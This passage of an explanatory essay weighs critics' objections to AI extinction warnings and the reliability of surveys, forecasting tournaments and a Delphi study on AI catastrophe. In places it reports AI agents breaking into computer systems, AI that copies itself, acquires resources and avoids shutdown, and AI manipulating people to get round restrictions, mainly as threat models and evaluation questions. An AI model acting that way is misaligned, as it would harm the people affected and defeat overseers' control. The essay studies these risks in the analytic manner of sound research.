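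These guests are not a representative sample of critics. Of the guests who discussed AI risk, more than 60% are academics or technology executives, and about 88% are men. The count also covers only conclusions about existential risk, so it can't show how often critics choose that subject over smaller disasters.

### Advocates put extinction first

The simplest explanation is that critics are responding to the warnings they hear. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety named extinction as the danger from AI, and Bensinger and colleagues write that laboratories are building technology likely to cause it.

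Some advocates want to be blunter still. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one describes advising the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. The California bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters took this as proof that the advice was completely wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial.

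In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) of the campaign group ControlAI reports that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. The public seems harder to persuade. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized trial from March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. According to the same post, PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction, drew around 300 people to its biggest protest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health.

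These results are compatible, since lawmakers at private briefings are a different audience from members of the public answering a survey. ControlAI's 112 lawmakers also backed a whole package, so their support doesn't show that extinction risk in particular persuaded them.

How well a message works has no bearing on whether it is true. But advocates' emphasis on the most extreme scenario explains why critics target it, without any bad faith, because people who reply to a public statement naturally address the claims in it.

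### Extinction as the case for drastic measures

Bensinger and colleagues want their forecast to prompt a rapid response from governments. Stopping the development of superintelligence would mean giving up a great deal, and the prospect of extinction is the most obvious justification for doing so. A critic who fears that policy therefore has a reason to dispute the forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor openly acknowledge this connection. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, and that people can and should stay in control of it. If they are right, drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence would make things much worse, for example by increasing inequality. They prefer to build society's resilience to many kinds of shocks.

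Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, questioned what the signatories of the 2023 statement believed. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything over to governments. Since none did, Lazar and colleagues inferred that most signatories thought the danger was some way off, and concluded that more urgent risks should come first.

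That last step is too quick, because preparing for a danger ten years away is already urgent if the preparation takes ten years. But their essay also argues that people can reduce today's harms without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance, and that anyone who can't manage those harms has little chance of managing later ones.

A policy's burdens are a good reason to demand strong evidence before adopting it, but they aren't evidence that the forecast behind it is wrong. Refuting the forecast undermines only the policies that depend on it. If extinction turned out to be very improbable, a worldwide halt to AI development might lose its main support, but the risk of a crippled hospital network would still be enough to justify requiring companies to report AI agents that break out of a test.

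### Who has to prove what?

Scientists usually expect the person making an extraordinary claim to supply the evidence. The claim that a technology will kill everyone is among the most extraordinary, so sceptics who follow this norm will resist that claim most strongly. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* states the norm in statistical terms. Forecasters begin with the base rate, or how often something has happened before. The base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of extinction from technology "ought to start from zero".

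It can't be right to give human extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a starting probability of zero would stay at zero even if a hostile machine had already killed half of humanity. A sceptic can start from a very small number instead. But humanity's survival so far is little evidence about machines that nobody has yet built, and any species able to check its own record must have survived until then.

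The philosopher Huw Price thinks the burden lies on the other side. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both have to act on uncertain evidence, and they set the bar according to which mistake would be worse.

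Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's management told the investigating commission that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers for the commission and found that they put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on risk taken from commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights. He concludes that people who want to set extinction risk aside need an exceptionally strong case.

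The two sides are partly talking about different things. Critics mean the evidence needed to believe that AI will cause extinction, while Price means the evidence needed to justify precautions. A doctor may keep a patient with chest pain overnight without believing that the patient is having a heart attack. So even a critic who reasonably refuses to believe the warning still needs to explain why no precaution is worthwhile.

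But halting a technology is a much bigger sacrifice than spending a night in hospital, and a low bar for taking a risk seriously doesn't determine how much we should give up to reduce it. Price also considers the objection that his principle could forbid almost anything, as long as somebody claims it could cause a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Critics reject those probabilities, so his answer won't persuade them.

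The burden-of-proof argument is a reason to withhold belief in a claim, but not to think it false. It is also much weaker against warnings of smaller disasters. Pandemics, blackouts and bank failures have all happened, so a warning that AI could cause another is far less extraordinary.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made the same complaint in 2024 and also called the extinction claim "very unlikely and speculative".

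She needs that addition because, if extinction were likely, a society would be right to neglect biased software in order to prevent it. The distraction argument therefore shows that the warnings do damage if they are false or get more attention than they deserve, but it can't show that they are false.

Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into steps. Talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy, let companies steer debate towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. These effects would then draw effort away from real harms. They find little evidence that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. More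 money could also pay for work on both present and future problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

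| Change in average rating after extinction headlines | First test | Repeat, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the last three rows should show falls. The only fall is 0.42 points, in how much people thought immediate harms would matter. It narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it didn't recur in the larger repeat. After the same correction, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 are statistically significant. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines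 they had read.

The experiments show that reading a few headlines doesn't make people care less about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from this that the distraction claim is untrue. People rating or ranking risks in a survey don't have to give anything up, whereas a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with one budget has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

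No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. The closest later study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of existential risk, if advanced AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. A starting estimate of 50% is unusual. The study was also about existential risk, so it doesn't show whether the audience became less concerned about other issues.

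### Sceptics who want more preparation

In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay on a big-tent safety movement in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that extinction warnings are wrong and also bad for AI safety, and they describe the ways governments fail to prepare for catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements to pandemic preparedness since the swine flu of 2009, and that governments never carried out most of them. They suspect this is because voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparation before one. They think cybersecurity is worse, because hardly anyone in the field models failures that spread from system to system. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, doesn't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks. When Dario Amodei warned that swarms of AI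 agents might take over the entire internet, Narayanan and Kapoor found the wording somewhat hyperbolic but thought the possibility deserved study. They also worry about slow damage, such as the decline of journalism as chatbots send readers to fewer news sites.

None of this depends on superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI amplifies weaknesses societies already have, so they object when advocates treat AI-assisted biological attacks as a problem to solve by aligning models. They don't object to weighing probabilities against losses for pandemics, but they reject doing so for extinction by AI.

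Their version of the distraction argument is about the news media. The agents' break-ins over the summer made a few headlines when they became public. Coxon's resignation and his prediction of extinction drew far more coverage, although the break-ins had actually happened.

This contrast doesn't show that one story displaced the other, since the break-ins were already getting little coverage before Coxon resigned. Narayanan and Kapoor offer other reasons for this: hacks are in the news every day, this one did no known harm to ordinary people, and only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup polls name AI or advancing computer technology as the country's most important problem. Coxon's resignation may even have drawn attention to the break-ins. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the dispute that followed his resignation, also told its audience about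 them.

In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats and mass unemployment valid things to worry about and said he was glad that people were researching them. He expects AI's effects to take decades rather than months or years, which would leave time to respond.

### Whom do the warnings serve?

Some critics suspect that warnings of extinction benefit AI companies. The *Nature* editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called the warnings a diversion by people who put large sums into AI companies. Lazar and colleagues pointed out that the industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement had proposed rules that would entrench their own power.

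A speaker's motive matters only when listeners can't check the argument for themselves and have to take the speaker's word. Coxon's thread relied heavily on what people inside the companies believe, so it is reasonable to ask what those people stand to gain.

But the industry's interests are divided. Texas Public Radio reports that Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown after Coxon's resignation, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most AI companies, argued against one. The investor Marc Andreessen, who called fears of existential risk overblown in 2023, co-founded a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation. If warnings of extinction were just good marketing, it would be odd for so much of the industry to fight them. A leading company could still gain from a slowdown that held back its rivals, so the suspicion has some basis. But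 it can't settle whether the warnings are true, and as Swoboda and colleagues note, many signatories of the 2023 statement had no such stake.

### When is it a straw man?

A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's claim that a critic attacks because it is easier to defeat. Whether the extinction scenario is a straw man depends on the opponent. Bensinger and colleagues do forecast extinction, so critics who dispute that forecast are answering them directly. But the same rebuttal doesn't address the concern of someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to make a pathogen that kills a million people.

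Critics can also address the right conclusion but rebut the wrong argument for it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fridman that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a desire to dominate. He may well be right, but Bostrom's argument requires only a goal that is easier to reach with more resources. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* suggests that many people make a related mistake, dismissing existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He sees the danger in the power that superintelligence would give anyone and in how much easier it would become to create dangerous technologies. Lazar and colleagues avoid this mistake. They doubt that rogue AI is the urgent problem because they expect a "rogue human" with AI's help to do similar harm much sooner.

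Advocates sometimes invite critics to attack the most extreme scenario and then complain when they do. *Promoting x-risks from AI as a global priority is likely to* warns against motte-and-bailey arguments, such as saying that AI will probably kill everyone and, when challenged, retreating to the easier claim that AI could cause terrible accidents. The post recommends agreeing on terms and scenarios at the start. Critics can make the opposite move by arguing that extinction is improbable and then opposing all preparation, as if that followed.

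The 2023 statement gave no probability of extinction, so a critic who replies only that extinction is unlikely hasn't contradicted it. Lazar and colleagues raised a better objection by asking why the statement singled out extinction when its preamble mentioned other serious risks.

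## How reliable are estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe?

A critic who calls extinction improbable is making an estimate, just as Hubinger was when he put the risk above 10%. People can estimate a probability by counting how often similar events have happened, calculating it from a model tested against observations, or using their judgement.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI rest only on judgement, and that governments shouldn't base policy on them. They contrast these estimates with those for car accidents and asteroid impacts. Car insurers count past accidents among similar drivers, and their answer might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. Scientists who estimate the risk from asteroids combine counting with a model. They have observed thousands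 of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size grows, so they can extend the pattern to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests.

### Nothing to count and nothing to calculate

Statisticians use the term "reference class" for the set of past events that a forecaster counts to estimate a probability. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek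 exit could still be classed as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. Extinction by AI is much further from any precedent. Low estimates also lack a close precedent, because no past century contained a superintelligence.

Nobody has a tested model of AI catastrophe either. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a model would need in order to evaluate the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They took no side on whether the claim is true. They compared the problem to an argument about whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't be used to settle that argument, however accurate it is in other ways.

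A model for testing the argument that AI could cause human extinction must include everything the argument depends on. The AI has to be able to take apart almost anything around it for resources, and human extinction has to be a possible outcome. Harm has to arise from smaller parts of the model rather than being built in as an option, as it would be in a program with two buttons labelled "help" and "harm". The AI also needs possible ways around its restrictions, such as manipulating people or copying itself. To prove anything with the model, experts must be able to work out the AI's best strategy. The real world has all the other features but is too complicated for experts to do this, and the toy problems they can solve leave out most of these features. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. An experiment wouldn't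 solve the problem, because running it would risk causing extinction.

### Can a track record replace an explanation?

We often trust people who can't explain their judgement but are usually right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't justify this trust for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The difference affects only one event in a hundred, and the penalty each time is tiny. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, we would need about a trillion. They conclude that nobody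 could ever detect this kind of exaggeration.

A few hundred forecasts could be enough to show that forecasters exaggerate small probabilities, if we group the forecasts by the probability assigned. Suppose forecasters gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance was one in a million. Almost certainly, none of the events would happen. If 1% were correct, the chance of that result would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. However, skill at forecasting coups and earthquakes may not carry over to superintelligence, which has no reference class, and nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction.

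Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about AI. They also argue that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters have reason to choose the high end of their range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the score rewards forecasters for giving the average of their range. As in Bates's simulation, that average is the overall chance of the event, so a forecaster who gives it isn't exaggerating.

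They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. Their list therefore can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions that people who chose a career in AI may be inclined to see less danger in it, which could make their estimates too low.

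### A low number or no number?

If nobody can estimate the risk, then 0.01% is as unfounded as 10%. This is a problem for the improbability objection, since "very unlikely" is also an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the problem by recommending policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about an event with no precedent.

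They ask readers to imagine the two of them announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Without evidence, nobody would believe them, because people already think a landing extremely improbable and an unsupported number gives them no reason to change their minds. Similarly, someone who already thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction has no reason to switch to zero after learning that the experts are guessing.

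Ezra Karger, an economist who has run large forecasting studies, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers already rely on unstated forecasts. A government that ignores a danger is treating it as small. If officials write down their estimate, others can at least challenge it. But a number can make a guess look like a measurement, and people can interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

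One compromise is to report how much evidence there is as well as what it supports. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. We have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the others. The evidence guarantees a star on only one side in six but allows for stars on as many as four. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility, and the gap between them represents ignorance. A single estimate of 1/3, based on the one star among the three visible sides, would not show that gap.

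Two experts can both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and mean very different things. One may assign 25% to evidence for catastrophe, 75% to evidence against it and nothing to ignorance. The other may assign 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% to ignorance. The ratio of for to against is the same, but for the second expert the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%. These shares are still judgements, so Lohn's method doesn't create evidence. It does separate the claim that there is good evidence against extinction from the claim that there is little evidence for it. Critics often confuse the two, but only the first supports a low probability.

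The problem is also less severe for smaller harms. Lohn notes that break-ins to computer systems are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them.

### What 2,778 researchers answered

The most quoted estimate comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), an October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent answered one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. Nearly all also answered a broader question by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, on the assumption that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people. The medians and means below come from the 2024 preprint.

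| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will the long-run outcome be extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

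The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Every question covers a permanent loss of power as well as extinction, so none of the answers is an estimate for extinction alone.

The second row is a reason to be cautious about using these numbers. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't be higher than the probability in the first row, yet the median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but they were random samples of the same group. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The broader question produced a lower mean even though it covers more kinds of bad outcome, perhaps because respondents had to leave some probability for good outcomes.

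Wording can have a much larger effect than this. In a related study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower when they first saw examples such as the odds of being killed by lightning and then answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), by the research group that ran the survey of AI researchers, replies that this effect has been found only once, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good defence of the survey's median as a record of what respondents believe, but it doesn't show that their belief is correct.

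Others questioned whether the respondents were representative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that the survey was biased towards alarm. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. AI Impacts had tried to avoid attracting worried researchers by leaving risk out of the invitation and paying participants $50. It also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was 5% too. So the result probably wasn't due to activists being overrepresented. But the matching medians also make it less clear that the estimates reflect careful thought about the subject.

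The survey is good evidence that concern is widespread among AI researchers. It is poor evidence that the risk is 5%.

### The forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could earn money for persuading others.

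The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The experts in the top two rows are AI specialists. The bottom two rows cover experts from all the fields, and their figures come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
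| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The AI experts thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and catastrophe just under six times as likely. Both groups thought catastrophe several times as likely as extinction. Even the medians of the superforecasters, the most sceptical group, leave roughly 1.7% for AI disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, more than four times their figure for extinction. The 1.7% is approximate because it comes from subtracting one median from another, and the median forecaster may be a different person for each question.

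Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had substantially changed the other's views.

### Why they disagree

The institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. They chose people who disagreed strongly, so the estimates don't represent superforecasters or experts in general. Over eight weeks in 2023, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned experts spent a median of 31.

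Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and any collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

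Participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as the nonprofit METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Weighting each possible answer by its probability, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's forecast and a typical concerned participant's only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, because almost all of the disagreement was about things that nobody expected to learn by 2030.

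The two groups agreed far more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population through misalignment, or push people's average rating of their own well-being below 4 out of 10. This question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so the totals alone don't show which change brought the groups together. Timing clearly mattered, though, since the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

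A sceptic in this study could think that AI had about a one in a thousand chance of ending civilization this century and an almost one in three chance of eventually doing severe harm. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

The groups had no agreed reference class for AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both observations are accurate, and there is no statistical rule for deciding which one AI resembles more.

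### Newer panels

Few newer studies include comparable questions about extinction. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. A 2026 Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's, covered catastrophes within five years.

The Harvard survey of March 2026 is more useful as a test of how easily opinions move than as an estimate. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions. Afterwards, 9 of the 15 people who had known little about the subject chose a higher range of probabilities, and none chose a lower one. None of the 10 self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. The audience's median rose by 20 percentage points, a jump that reflects the wide ranges people had to choose from. The average rose by only six points.

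*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a more careful project, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in its first three rounds, which covered AI progress, its use in science, and its adoption and social effects. Even so, the institute had to reword one result in its forum post *Introducing LEAP* after a complaint about a figure of 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched events. An expert could therefore answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose it.

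### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* (2025) scores 38 of the 172 questions. AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
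|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are only four results, and all of them came from the same wave of progress in language models, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Forecasters also overestimated at least one other technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did.

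Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change.

The writer Benjamin Todd scored other forecasts in October 2026 and also found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predictions for 2025 benchmark scores were mostly close. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasters across the whole field have few settled questions to learn from. Still, anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk depends on AI progressing slowly should now raise that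 estimate.

### From capability to extinction

For a powerful AI to cause extinction, somebody has to build it, and then it has to kill everyone. Benchmark scores are mainly evidence about the first step, so people who underestimated AI's abilities may not have underestimated the risk of extinction.

The sceptics in the 2023 study gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%, so almost all of their disagreement was about what would happen next. If only such an AI could cause an existential catastrophe, becoming certain that it would arrive would raise the sceptics' overall risk estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13% (0.12 ÷ 0.90).

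An earlier arrival could raise the risk at that stage too, because societies would have less time to prepare and the systems would have more years to do harm before 2100. The speed of progress is also evidence against the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, which was one of their reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. But how much to raise the estimate is again a matter of judgement, because we can't tell from a high score in mathematics what an AI will try to do or whether people could stop it.

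The Forecasting Research Institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The experts as a group were less surprised by AI's progress and more worried about extinction, but the most accurate individuals were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

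## What could happen between today's harms and extinction?

Forecasters have more evidence about smaller harms than about extinction, because AI systems have already crashed cars, leaked private data and broken into companies' computers. But forecasters have no tested way to use these cases to estimate the probability of much larger harms, so they still rely heavily on judgement.

### The Delphi study

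The fullest attempt at a severity distribution for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026). This Delphi study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, held monthly from September to November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons for them, without names, and could then revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

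The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, from biased decisions and fraud to weapons and AI systems with aims of their own. Members rated the severity of only those risks they knew something about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The levels covered ten types of harm, and these are the thresholds for two of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
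|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

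Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold on their scale at $10 billion, but existing estimates already put the annual damage from some risks above that. They raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the level below it unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any level. The scale also covers damage that can't be counted in deaths or dollars, such as a global collapse of democracy, which ranks as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

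Panel members filled in the scale for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organizations add no further measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The description of the second scenario was deliberately brief, so members may have imagined quite different policies.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
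|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead.

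Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The panel gave a lot of weight to harms between negligible and catastrophic. Its average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). If 21.5% of the probability is on level 5, the rest must average about 3.1, close to "substantial". This supports the claim that very harmful outcomes short of extinction are probable enough to matter. The experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on level 5.

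### How much the panel's numbers can support

The 21.5% chance of catastrophe could include $100 billion losses in which nobody died, so it can't be read as the chance of a million deaths. The results don't show which kind of harm each panel member had in mind. With environmental harm, for example, it is hard to see how the energy and materials used by data centres could kill a million people by 2030, but much easier to imagine them contributing to $100 billion of damage. Only 34 panel members claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any of the 24 risks.

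The top level also includes extinction, which the panel didn't estimate separately, so the results don't show the likelihood of outcomes between a million deaths and extinction.

We also can't add up the 24 risks, because the categories overlap. A pathogen that someone designs with AI's help could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If a single event lay behind every category, the chance would be only as high as the highest single estimate, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the panel for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

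The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general. Saeri and colleagues contacted 826 people from their own database and other participants' recommendations, and 163 completed the survey. The other 40% or so of the panel came through a public sign-up form or targeted outreach. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and specialists may be most concerned about the risks they study. The panel's members were chosen for their knowledge of AI risks and had no record of accurate forecasting.

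Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But their threshold was about 800 million deaths, 800 times as many as in the Delphi study, and a financial loss alone didn't count. The lower figures therefore neither refute nor confirm the Delphi panel's estimates.

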